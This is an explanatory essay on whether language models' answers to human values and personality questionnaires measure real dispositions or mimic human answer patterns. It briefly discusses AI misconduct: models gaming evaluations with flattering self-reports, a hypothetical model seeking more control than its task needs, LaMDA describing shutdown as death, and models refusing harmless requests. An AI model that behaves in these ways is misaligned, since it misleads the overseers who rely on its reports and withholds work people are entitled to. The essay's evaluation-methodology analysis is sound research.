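# Human-like answers from language models: valid measurement or mimicry

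## Giving human questionnaires to language models

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Researchers now routinely give these models questionnaires designed for people, on personality, values, moral judgement and political opinion. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work, which is named after psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement.

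People's ratings of different values are related in a regular way. Someone who cares a lot about excitement tends to care about pleasure too, and to give less weight to following rules. When psychologists plot these relations, the values form a circle, with compatible values next to each other and opposed values across from each other. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave a standard values questionnaire to six models from 2023 and 2024 and, under one kind of instruction, found much the same circle. This result is hard to interpret because the circle would look the same under either of two explanations. The models may have something like values, organised roughly as human values are, which the questionnaire measures. Or they may only have learned from human writing which answers usually go together.

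### How a questionnaire works in people

A psychological questionnaire consists of short statements, called items, that respondents rate on a numbered scale. A respondent can misread an item or interpret it in an unusual way, so several items target the same trait, and the researcher averages the answers into a score. Psychologists can't observe the trait directly, so they infer it from the answers, assuming that the trait causes them. They also run various tests of a questionnaire's validity, which is whether it measures what it is supposed to measure.

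Rozen and colleagues used the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR), by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Each of its 57 items is a one-sentence portrait of a person. In Schwartz's *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021), for example, "It is important to her to have a good time" measures hedonism, and "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" measures conformity. Respondents rate how similar the person is to themselves, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The items never mention values as such, because Schwartz reasons that people who have never put their values into words can still recognise them when comparing themselves with somebody else.

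Three items measure each of 19 values. To score a value, a researcher averages its three ratings and subtracts the respondent's average over all 57 items. If a woman rates the hedonism items 5, 5 and 4, and her overall average is 4.2, her hedonism score is 4.67 minus 4.2, or about +0.5. Subtracting the overall average is called centring. It removes a general habit of giving high ratings and leaves her priorities. The theory is about priorities because people usually have to trade one value off against another when they act.

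### Schwartz's circle and the Big Five

Schwartz treats values as broad goals that guide a person across situations and that differ in importance from one person to the next. In his theory, some of these goals are easy to pursue together, while others conflict. For example, a person can seek pleasure and novelty in the same action much more easily than novelty and security. Arranging values by compatibility gives the circle, and the 19 values are slices of it with no sharp borders.

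On the circle, openness to change (independent thought, stimulation, pleasure) lies opposite conservation (security, tradition, conformity), and self-enhancement (power, achievement) lies opposite self-transcendence. Self-transcendence covers benevolence, which is concern for people close to oneself, and universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature.

The human evidence for this arrangement is strong. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, analysed answers from 53,472 people in 32 language versions. In the pooled data, all 19 values fell in the predicted order around the circle. Individual groups fit less consistently. On one of the map's two dimensions, 40 of the 49 groups met the usual threshold for agreement with the pooled map, while Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly missed it. Of the 19 values,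 caring for people close to oneself had the highest typical score, about +0.8 after centring, and power over other people had the lowest, about −1.4.

Personality research mostly uses a different scheme, the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a proneness to anxiety and other negative emotions). A typical item reads "I see myself as someone who is outgoing, sociable". Big Five questionnaires measure how people usually behave and feel, whereas the PVQ-RR measures what they find important. Big Five items should also form five fairly separate clusters, rather than the ring expected for the PVQ-RR.

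### From ratings to a structure

Both patterns come out of correlations. Suppose a few hundred people complete a values questionnaire, and take just four of the portraits: a person who wants a good time, one who wants excitement, one who never wants to annoy anyone and one who wants to obey the rules. For each pair of items the researcher computes a correlation, which is +1 if the two ratings rise and fall together perfectly across respondents, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises. With invented but plausible numbers, the result might be:

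| | Good time | Excitement | Never annoy | Obey rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good time | 1 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Excitement | 0.6 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Never annoy | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Obey rules | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |

Factor analysis accounts for such a table with a smaller number of hidden variables, called factors. It treats each standardised rating as a factor multiplied by the item's loading, plus a remainder specific to that item. When two items depend on the same factor, their correlation equals the product of their loadings, so loadings of about 0.77 on a "fun" factor reproduce the 0.6 correlation between good time and excitement (0.77 × 0.77 ≈ 0.6). A "restraint" factor does the same for the other pair. To get a correlation of −0.3 between items from different pairs, the two factors must correlate at −0.5, because 0.77 × 0.77 × −0.5 ≈ −0.3. The calculation yields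 only these numbers. The researcher adds the factors' names and the claim that something inside the respondents corresponds to each factor.

Multidimensional scaling turns the same table into a map on which items with higher correlations lie closer together. If distance is 1 minus the correlation, the items within each pair should lie 0.4 apart, and items from different pairs 1.3 apart. A computer then places four points on a flat surface so that the distances between them are as close to these targets as possible. A rectangle about 0.4 by 1.27 gets within roughly 0.03 of every target. With 19 values instead of four items, correlations fall gradually from one value to the next and then rise again, and the points form a ring.

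A map of this kind has no natural orientation, so Rozen and colleagues rotated and shifted the map of each model's answers to fit the human map as well as possible. They then added up the squared distances between matching values. A total of zero would mean that the maps coincide. This total is one measure of structural match, the agreement between the pattern of correlations among a model's answers and the pattern found in people.

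### How a model answers

Correlations can't be calculated if all respondents give identical answers, and this is a problem with language models.

The simplest procedure is to paste the questionnaire into the prompt, the model's input text. In their basic prompt, Rozen and colleagues supplied all 57 items at once and instructed the model to rate how much each person described "is like you", without explaining itself. A model predicts each new piece of text from everything before it, including its own earlier ratings, so its answer to item 40 can depend on its answers to items 1 to 39. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a different survey in which each question was sent in a separate call with no record of earlier answers, so consistency across questions could not come from the model rereading what it had already written.

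A model's answers also depend heavily on its training. A base model has learned only to predict text, mostly from books, articles and websites, so it continues a questionnaire as it would any other document, in some plausible way. A tuned model is a base model trained further, on human-written examples and human feedback, to follow instructions and act as an assistant. Nearly all public chatbots are tuned, and they usually answer in the character of the assistant unless the prompt asks for something else. For example, *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) used a Russian prompt that begins, in translation, "You are a human taking a psychological questionnaire", and then requires answers that correspond to "your views", though it is not obvious whose views those would be.

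Asking the same question many times does not produce a varied sample by itself. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. At zero the program picks the likeliest continuation every time, and repeated runs come out nearly identical. Higher settings add variation, but random variation around one set of ratings need not resemble the differences between people. Researchers therefore use persona prompts, which instruct a model to answer as a described person. Rozen and colleagues tried several kinds:

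- a title and surname;
- an age, gender, occupation and hobby;
- a two- or three-sentence character sketch that the model had written itself;
- a "value anchor", which names one thing the person cares about, such as "obeying all rules and laws".

They ran each prompt type 300 times per model and temperature setting. The value anchors matched the human circle most closely. An anchor names only one value, so the model has to rate the other 18 using what it has learned about how values go together.

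### Who the respondent is

In each of these experiments, a single model completed all 300 questionnaires, whereas a human sample would have involved 300 people. The correlations therefore describe how the model's ratings vary together when the description in the prompt changes. They provide evidence about how well the model represents human differences, but may provide very little about how it behaves when the prompt doesn't describe a person.

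Ye and colleagues find that some researchers treat a model as one individual, while others treat it as a population of characters. Researchers can also treat each model as one member of a sample. *GYROval* (2026) lists a study by Zhang and Han that gave an older Schwartz questionnaire to 30 models from ten developers. Correlations across models show how models differ from one another, which is a different question from those the first two approaches address.

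Philosophers have not settled what answers a questionnaire given to a language model either. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware it runs on. If so, every fresh run of a questionnaire has a new respondent. Shanahan describes models as role-playing a distribution of characters at once, in which case a single set of answers is more like a sample from that distribution than a description of any one character. In practice, researchers who make claims about "the model's values" have to specify whether they mean those of the default assistant, one persona, or the whole range of characters that prompts can bring out.

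### Two readings, and why the choice matters

A self-report is a model's answer to a question about itself, usually a rating on a numbered scale. A disposition is a model's stable tendency to choose or act in a certain way across situations.

**The measurement reading:** the self-reports have a human-like structure because they reflect real dispositions of the model, which are organised in a similar way.

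According to the mimicry reading, the model has learned from human text which answers tend to go together, so its self-reports have a human-like structure even though it lacks the dispositions they would normally indicate.

Whether a model's answers are valid measurements or mimicry matters most before deployment, when a developer has to judge how the model will act in untested situations. Questionnaires are tempting for this purpose because they are cheap and easy to score. *AI Psychometrics* proposes them as diagnostic tools, on the grounds that models pick up traits from their training text that can affect their behavior in use. Its abstract also allows for mimicry, referring to the values and biases that models "exhibit (or mimic)".

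Suppose a model will manage a company's accounts with little supervision. According to Ye and colleagues, models tend to rate benevolence and universalism high and power low. If the measurement reading is right, low power ratings are some evidence that this model will not try to gain more control than its task requires. On the mimicry reading, they are evidence that it has learned how decent people fill in questionnaires, and how it will handle the accounts remains unknown. Alarming scores would also leave its conduct unknown, and could lead a developer to hold back a model that behaves well. A developer who retrained a model until its questionnaire scores improved would, on the mimicry reading, have no particular reason to expect better choices from it.

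## When a human-like pattern counts as evidence

Choosing between the measurement and mimicry readings requires knowing what a human-like pattern of answers is evidence for. Psychologists have argued about what people's answers are evidence for since the 1950s, and most of their tools also apply to language models.

### Construct validity

Some tests can be checked against an obvious standard, as when an employer compares typing test scores with how fast new staff type. No such standard exists for anxiety, or for the importance someone attaches to power. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed a way to validate tests of such attributes. They call the attribute behind the answers a construct. A construct comes with claims about how people who have it will probably act in particular situations, so a disposition is a construct. Construct validity is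 the degree to which the construct accounts for the differences in scores.

Cronbach and Meehl's main example is an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is and 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, but hardly at all with career aims or social class. Only anxiety fits all of these results. Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the laws that connect a construct to observations and to other constructs. A test gains support as more of the network's predictions come true.

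Two of their warnings matter for language models. The first is that high agreement among a test's items can be misleading. They cite a reasoning test whose scores depended strongly on a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the item. The second is that coaching can raise test scores without improving performance in school, in which case the test measures ability poorly. If coaching improves both, the test still measures ability. Retraining a model until its questionnaire answers improve is a form of coaching, so the same standard applies.

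### Two traits and two methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned this kind of checking into a procedure in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. The researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and puts all the correlations into one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The numbers below come from the paper's made-up example, cut down to two traits and two methods. Campbell and Fiske did not name the traits or methods, so the labels here are only for illustration.

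| | Sociability, questionnaire | Diligence, questionnaire | Sociability, colleagues' ratings | Diligence, colleagues' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociability, questionnaire | 0.89 | | | |
| Diligence, questionnaire | 0.51 | 0.89 | | |
| Sociability, colleagues' ratings | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.93 | |
| Diligence, colleagues' ratings | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The table's diagonal gives each measure's reliability, or how well it agrees with itself. Convergent validity is agreement between different methods meant to measure the same trait, shown here by the two correlations of 0.57. Discriminant validity means that measures of different traits do not agree strongly.

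Campbell and Fiske set four conditions. The 0.57 correlation should be clearly above zero. It should be higher than 0.22, the correlation between measures that share neither trait nor method. It should also be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method. It is higher than that correlation for the questionnaire (0.51) but lower for the colleagues' ratings (0.68), perhaps because colleagues who like someone rate that person highly on everything. Finally, the traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the method, which takes at least three traits to check.

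These comparisons are needed because every score mixes a trait with a method. In a simple statistical model, a standardised score equals *t* times the trait, plus *m* times a method effect, plus a remainder. Suppose that *t* is 0.7, *m* is 0.5, and the traits and methods are all unrelated to one another (invented numbers). Two measures of the same trait by different methods then correlate at *t*², or 0.49. Two measures of different traits by the same method correlate at *m*², or 0.25, even though the traits are unrelated. Two measures of the same trait by the same method correlate at *t*² + *m*², or 0.74. A researcher who sees only the 0.74 can't tell how much of it comes from the trait, because the same figure would appear if the trait had no effect and *m* were 0.86.

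Campbell and Fiske reprint results from a 1937 experiment that measured hunger and thirst in animals with an obstruction box and an activity wheel. On the wheel, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87, about as strongly as the wheel's hunger measure correlated with its own retest (0.83). Hunger on the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger in the box, so most of what the wheel measured was evidently specific to the wheel.

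*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) also applies the matrix, but its two "methods" are both Big Five questionnaires, so both depend on the model rating statements. Campbell and Fiske would put agreement between the two questionnaires nearer to reliability, which they define as agreement between very similar methods. For validity, they require methods that are as different as possible.

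The method effect in models can be large. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, compared items such as "I worry about things" with reversed ones such as "I keep my cool". Someone who answers based on content and agrees with the first kind should disagree with the second. Among 20,993 people, average ratings on the two kinds of item correlated between −0.69 and −0.82, depending on the trait. Across 56 tuned models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to a preference for one end of the scale, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. These figures describe differences between models in their default character and don't cover studies in which one model answers as many personas.

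### The causal definition

Correlations play a large part in 1950s work on validity. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) instead defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores.

Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, contains an early version of the argument. In one of its examples, the loudness of thunder correlates almost perfectly with the brightness of lightning, because both depend on the strength of the discharge and its distance from the observer, but a sound meter doesn't measure light. Borsboom also separates validity, a property a test has or lacks, from validation, the work of finding out whether the test has it. Observed correlations that match a theory's predictions corroborate the theory that the test is valid, but they aren't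 what makes it valid.

Under the causal definition, a questionnaire can give accurate ratings of a model and still be invalid. Suppose the model that manages a company's accounts does avoid taking more control than it needs, but gives low power ratings only because assistants in its training text describe themselves modestly. The ratings are then accurate by coincidence, and they could stay just as low if later training made the model more inclined to seek control.

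In their review, Ye and colleagues use a weaker definition. They define a construct in a language model as a "synthetic behavioral manifestation", meaning a systematic pattern of responses, and make no claim about an underlying psychological state. This is reasonable for describing what models do, but predicting their conduct also requires some reason to think that whatever produces the ratings affects the choices.

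The causal definition is hard to apply to people because psychologists can seldom change a person's trait and see whether the scores change. Researchers can sometimes do roughly this with models by altering their internal states, so the definition may be easier to apply to models.

### Comparing people with models

A test can work in two populations without giving comparable scores. The scores are comparable only if the test has measurement invariance, which means that respondents with the same level of the trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, P(answer | trait, group) = P(answer | trait), where the bar means "given". An item is biased if group membership still helps predict the answer once the trait level is known.

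Suppose a human and a model each rate the portrait of a person who wants to have a good time. The human's expected rating is 2 plus their level of hedonism, but the model has learned to disclaim personal pleasures, so its expected rating is 1 plus its level. If both are at level 3, their expected ratings are 5 and 4. Comparing these ratings would suggest that the model cares less about pleasure, even though both have the same level of hedonism.

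Psychologists usually check invariance in three steps. They check that the same items belong to the same factors in both groups, then that the loadings are equal, and then that the baseline ratings (the 2 and the 1 in the example) are equal. Comparing average scores requires all three, but comparing how traits correlate requires only the first two, so a match in correlations can be meaningful even when a comparison of averages isn't.

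Methodologists disagree about whether the strictest step is too strict or whether ignoring it distorts the conclusions. Value surveys fail it even between human populations, according to *GYROval*. With models, there is also an earlier question of whether the trait means the same thing for a model as for a person, which Ye and colleagues call construct equivalence. It isn't obvious, for example, what conformity would mean for a program that has no neighbours.

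In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) could not test invariance between people and GPT models on a 60-item personality questionnaire. The test requires the expected factors to fit each group separately. For GPT-3.5, the calculation gave impossible correlations above 1, and for GPT-4 it reached no solution. Even among the 365 people, the fit was mediocre.

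### The argument, premise by premise

The inference from "the answers look human" to "the test measures in models what it measures in people" needs four premises:

1. In people, the questionnaire measures a certain trait.
2. In people, this trait produces a certain pattern in the answers.
3. A model's answers show the same pattern.
4. The pattern in the model's answers comes from the same kind of trait as it does in people.

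The first premise is less secure than it looks. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown, because few researchers have done the work Cronbach and Meehl recommended. Schwartz's value circle has better support than most, since researchers have found it in dozens of countries. But a recurring structure is only one kind of evidence, and the links between values and behaviour also matter.

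The problem with the second premise is that the pattern describes differences between people. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden accept that a trait can cause such differences, but they argue that this doesn't justify causal conclusions about processes within one individual. Researchers need to model those processes to draw such conclusions. Similarly, when one model answers as 300 personas, the pattern describes differences between the personas, and the default assistant may have no corresponding trait.

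Whether the third premise is true depends on the model, the prompt and the statistic. For example, a comparison of correlation patterns may ignore how strong the correlations are overall, so a model whose answers correlate much too strongly can still score well. The choice of sample also matters. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) omits factor analysis on the grounds that it is unclear how to assemble a sample of respondents from language models.

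The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, and Peereboom and colleagues complain that researchers rarely acknowledge assumptions of this sort. Things other than a real trait can also produce the pattern, which makes the premise less plausible. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 47 text-generating models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 questions about work as those employees would. They scored each set of answers from 0 to 1 for similarity to a human sample of 263, combining five comparisons, including the pattern of correlations between items.

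The best model scored 0.813, and a Gaussian copula scored 0.824. The copula is a standard statistical formula that generates random answers with a given spread for each item and given correlations between items, and it has no dispositions. The comparison somewhat favours the copula, because Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted it to 163 people who were also in the human sample. But a second group of 100 real people scored below the best models, so the score can't distinguish people from programs at this sample size.

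The copula took its correlations from the answers of people, who presumably did have dispositions. A language model has a comparable source in its training text. An item's wording also often reveals which trait it measures. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reports that a program that compares the meanings of sentences matched 77–81% of standard items to the right trait from their wording alone. The pattern would therefore probably appear even if the fourth premise were false, so it can't support that premise by itself, though this doesn't prove the premise false for any particular model.

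### Likelihood ratios

Probability theory makes this precise. The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more probable it is under one explanation than under the other:

P(pattern | disposition) / P(pattern | mimicry)

This is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds by it gives the updated odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however striking the pattern looks.

Suppose that, before seeing any results, someone thinks there is a 25% chance (odds of 1 to 3) that a model has a certain disposition. Out of 400 such models, 100 would have the disposition and 300 would be mimics. All the numbers in this table are invented, and each row starts again from 25%.

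| Result | If the model has the disposition | If it is a mimic | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural match | 0.80 (80 of 100) | 0.75 (225 of 300) | 1.07 | 26% |
| Passes a behavioural test | 0.60 (60 of 100) | 0.10 (30 of 300) | 6 | 67% |

In the first row, 305 models show the human pattern, and 80 of them (26%) have the disposition. In the second, 90 models pass the behavioural test, and 60 of them (67%) have the disposition. Of the models with the disposition, 80% show the human pattern and only 60% pass the behavioural test, but the pattern is nearly worthless as evidence because most of the mimics show it too.

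A behavioural test can still have a low ratio. If the test is a written scenario in which any mimic trained on enough text can pick the approved choice, half the mimics might pass. The ratio would then drop to 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and the probability would rise only to 29%. In a useful test, a model that has the disposition would behave differently from one that only knows what people usually say.

The true values in the ratio are unknown, and people who agree about every experiment can still disagree about them. Much of the dispute over the two readings is about the denominator, which is how likely a model without the disposition would be to produce the same answers. There are also several kinds of mimic, and some would pass tests that others fail.

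### When pieces of evidence overlap

Weak evidence can add up. If ten questionnaires each gave a structural match with a ratio of 1.07, multiplying the ratios would give about 1.9 and raise the probability from 25% to 39%. Multiplying is valid only if the results are independent under each explanation, which means that the outcome of one questionnaire doesn't change the chances of a match on the next, both among models with the disposition and among mimics.

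Questionnaires given to the same model are unlikely to meet this condition. A mimic that has learned how people's answers correlate on one personality questionnaire has probably learned it for the others, which have similar items and appear in the same psychology literature. After the first match, the other nine matches are close to certain under both explanations, so their ratios are close to 1 and the probability stays near 26%.

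The correct rule is to multiply the odds by the ratio for the new result given the earlier ones. Suppose a model that passed the behavioural test in the table also passes a second test. If the two tests were independent and equally strong, the combined ratio would be 36 and the probability 92%. But if, among models that passed the first test, 90% of those with the disposition and 60% of the mimics would pass the second, the new ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises from 67% to 75%. If the second test only rewords the first, and every model that passes one passes the other, the probability stays at 67%.

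This is also why Campbell and Fiske wanted methods to be as different as possible. They draw a comparison with a historian, who can be fairly confident about a past event when many independent sources agree on it. Ten chronicles copied from one another provide about as much evidence as one. Two measures of a language model can look quite different and still share a source of agreement, which may be the training text, the rating format, or the model's recognition that it is taking a test.

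### When the pattern isn't human

With the invented numbers above, the absence of the human pattern is also weak evidence against the disposition. The pattern is missing in 20 of the 100 models with the disposition and 75 of the 300 mimics, so a model without the pattern still has a 21% chance of having the disposition, down from 25%.

After failing to recover the human factors, Peereboom and colleagues suggest that the traits "may not exist in LLMs at all". Their results count against reading the questionnaire scores as measurements. But a test can fail either because the trait is missing or because it doesn't affect the answers, and factor analysis can't distinguish the two.

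Their sampling method adds to the doubt. They ran the same questionnaire about 400 times per model at varying temperatures, without personas, so they were mostly analysing random variation around one model's answers. They had to leave out GPT-4 Turbo because its answers to some items never varied, which either a firm disposition or a rigid habit of answering could cause.

A model's dispositions might also have a structure of their own. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered 45 human questionnaires under neutral prompts. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation between models in the questionnaires' main scores. The answers therefore had some structure, even if it wasn't the set of traits the questionnaires were written to measure. The dimension could reflect a broad disposition or a difference in how favourably models describe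 themselves, and its size doesn't show which.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) provides more direct evidence that self-reports can miss a real difference. Contreras wrote a questionnaire about things that models in particular do, such as refusing harmless requests, and had people rate samples of the same models' actual replies. The human raters and a panel of AI judges largely agreed on which models were more cautious (correlation 0.63). The models' own ratings of their caution correlated −0.14 with the human ratings, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 25 models.

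## What "mimicry" can mean, and whether a mimic can have values

If a model's ratings of its own caution don't reflect how cautious it is, as in Contreras's study, the ratings must come from something other than its actual caution. They could have several different sources, and a test that detects one can miss another.

### Four sources of a human-like answer

Suppose a model gives 5 out of 6 to the portrait of a person who wants to obey the rules. Leaving aside a real disposition, the rating could come from:

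- recall, if the training text included the questionnaire with typical answers and the model repeats them;
- wording, if the model has already given a 5 to a portrait about obeying laws and rates any phrase with a similar meaning similarly;
- approval, if the model gives whatever answer makes a decent, helpful character look good;
- simulation, if the model represents a certain kind of person, including what that person cares about, and this representation also drives its choices.

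Recall, wording and approval are mimicry in the ordinary sense, because the model gives a person's answers without having the disposition behind them. Simulation is harder to classify because it involves a causally active value, meaning an internal state that, when changed, changes the model's choices in the way we would expect from that value.

The table gives the predictions for each source. The last row covers a real disposition and assumes that it also produces the ratings. "New conversation" means one with a different opening prompt, because repeating the same prompt would reproduce nearly any answer.

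| Source of the ratings | Reworded items | Choices instead of ratings | New conversation | Altered internal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Human pattern weakens or disappears | Choices unrelated to ratings | Same answers return | Blocking the memory changes ratings but not choices |
| Wording | Pattern survives if the meaning does | Choices unrelated to ratings | Same pattern returns | Changing how the model reads trait words changes ratings but hardly affects choices |
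| Approval | Flattering answers survive while the approved answer is obvious | Choices match ratings only where the approved option is obvious | Same profile returns unless the prompt changes what counts as good | Changing the state that tracks approval shifts many traits at once |
| Simulation | Pattern survives | Choices match ratings while the character lasts | A new character can bring new ratings and choices | Changing the character's value changes ratings and choices together |
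| Real disposition | Pattern survives | Choices match ratings even where the approved option is unclear or costly | Same choices return | Changing the value changes ratings and choices together |

Real models may mix these, for example by recalling famous items and relying on wording for the rest. The mix affects how informative a test is. Suppose a third of mimics rely on recall, a third on wording and a third on approval (all numbers here are invented). A researcher rewords the items, and 10% of the recall mimics and 90% of the others keep the human pattern, or 63% of mimics overall. If 90% of models with the disposition also keep it, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.63, or about 1.4. Few of the remaining mimics rely on recall, so a second rewording with the same pass rates has a ratio of only about 1.05.

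A choice test in which the approved option isn't obvious would do better. If 10% of recall mimics, 10% of wording mimics, 20% of approval mimics and 60% of models with the disposition pass it, the ratio is 4.5. But neither this test nor a change to internal states would do much to distinguish simulation from a real disposition. Researchers have to change the character to do that, and even then the result can be hard to interpret.

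### Actors, imitators and a model with one character

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes two people, Roberta and Callum, who play a game as the Ruthless Queen and Cadenza the Bard. The Queen's behaviour is hard to predict without considering what she wants. Roberta has other desires, such as keeping the game going and enjoying herself. If she completed a values questionnaire as the Queen, her ratings would stay consistent when the questions were reworded and would predict the Queen's decrees, but they would not predict how Roberta treats Callum after the game.

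It makes sense to ask what Roberta is like when she isn't acting, but it may not make sense to ask this of a language model, which may simply begin another role when one ends. A person who is pretending keeps their own identity while playing a role, but according to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), models have no unique character and can take on many different ones.

People can also acquire a value by imitation. Suppose a student starts recycling because his housemates do it and he wants them to like him. At first he would stop if they moved out. Ten years later he lives alone, still sorts his rubbish, and pays extra for goods with less packaging. He now cares about waste. His original motive made his early recycling poor evidence that he cared about the environment, but his later choices are still evidence that he does.

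A hypothetical model might play the same law-abiding character in every conversation, whatever the prompt, and always make choices that match its ratings. Simulation and a real disposition would then make the same predictions throughout the table. Anyone who still called this model a mimic would have to appeal to something other than its conduct, such as how it came to behave this way, the possibility that something in the system has other goals, or a lack of feeling. Existing models are not this consistent, since persona prompts easily change their answers, but the case isolates what the philosophical dispute is about.

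### The mimicry argument

In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) define mimicry by how a resemblance comes about. Viceroy butterflies evolved to look like monarch butterflies, which are toxic, because predators avoid monarchs. The monarch's wing pattern (S1) normally indicates toxicity (F), and the viceroy has a similar pattern (S2). The viceroy is a mimic because the predators' reaction explains its wings better than any toxicity of its own would. A mimic can still have F under this definition, and the viceroy might happen to be toxic to some predators.

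A low rating for power fits the same scheme. S1 is a person's low rating, F is that person's disposition to leave control to others, and S2 is the model's low rating. The audience is users and researchers, who are used to treating such ratings as a sign of the disposition.

Schwitzgebel and Pober's argument about consciousness has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In cases of mimicry, S2 is not normally enough to infer F.
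2. An important range of AI systems mimic the signs of consciousness.
3. So in these systems, the features that normally indicate consciousness in people are not enough to infer it.

The first premise applies unchanged to values, because it is about what an observer can infer from a resemblance, whatever F is.

The second needs a new defence. Schwitzgebel and Pober base it on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. This stage rewards only similarity to human text. The model's answers depend on what people wrote about the world, and a different world would change them only if it changed the writing. This applies to a base model's ratings of power as much as to its descriptions of feelings.

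The second premise fits tuned models less well. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that later training also rewards correct answers and successful action, so these models are no longer pure mimics, but they think pretraining remains the main explanation for human-like output. The exception is larger for values, because developers train models' conduct directly. If training has repeatedly rewarded a model for refusing harmful requests, this reward is part of the reason it refuses them. Its description of itself as harmless may have a separate origin. The second premise is therefore more convincing for self-reports than for choices, and it follows that a self-report alone doesn't establish that a model has a value.

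Schwitzgebel and Pober are also pessimistic about finding better evidence. They consider every current argument for consciousness in these systems dubious, largely because scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness. This reason for pessimism doesn't apply to evidence about values, because finding out whether a model gives up control when it could keep it doesn't require such a theory.

They also allow that a mimic could acquire the trait it appears to have. If the easiest way to grow a monarch's wing pattern were to produce a toxic chemical, a butterfly under pressure to look like a monarch would become toxic. Language models might likewise succeed at imitation by developing internal states that resemble people's. This is more likely when the audience is harder to satisfy. The obvious way to behave over a long period as if you had a long-term memory is to have one, but many audiences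 are satisfied with less. A model can complete a questionnaire without making any choice that requires it to give anything up. Months of varied work with real trade-offs would put far more pressure on a model to have something that works like a value.

### The gaming problem

In *What Has Feelings?* (2023), Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch reach a similar conclusion from research on animal sentience, the capacity to feel. Biologists look for markers of pain, such as tending a wound or giving up something valuable to avoid a harmful stimulus once the stimulus is severe enough. When an octopus or a crab shows many different markers, pain is the best explanation, because the animal doesn't know what people find convincing.

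A language model has a great deal of such information. In 2022 the engineer Blake Lemoine leaked conversations in which LaMDA, a Google chatbot, described being turned off as "exactly like death". Andrews and Birch don't count this as evidence of feeling, because LaMDA's training text contained countless descriptions of fear that people find believable. They call it gaming when a system without feelings draws on human text to produce behaviour that persuades people it has feelings, even if the system has no intention to deceive.

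In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch compares this to greenwashing. While managing a charity's money, he found investment funds that used a list of criteria to exclude the companies with the biggest fossil fuel reserves. Oil and gas multinationals were still among the funds' top holdings, because they had learned to meet the criteria. Birch adds that a perfect score may count against a company, since an honest one would probably miss a few items on an imperfect list.

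The same reasoning applies to values questionnaires, which are published lists of criteria. If a model's answers fit Schwartz's circle more neatly than those of most groups of people, the model deserves some suspicion.

Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, put about 50 questions on consciousness to models from three families and found that they consistently denied being sentient. Developers can train a model to deny having feelings, so a denial by itself is no better evidence than LaMDA's plea. Kaiser and Enderby therefore compared the answers with the output of classifiers they trained to read the models' internal activations.

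Developers could also try to prevent gaming by keeping the relevant writing out of a model's training data. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner suggested something like this for their test of AI consciousness, which asks about ideas such as ghosts and body swaps. Birch objects that language models need too much text for anyone to check all of it for relevant passages. Human writing about honesty and power would be at least as hard to remove.

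Birch recommends looking for markers in a system's computations because the system would be less able to game them. Doing this for consciousness requires a theory of which computations matter, but researchers studying values can look for a causally active value and check it against the model's choices.

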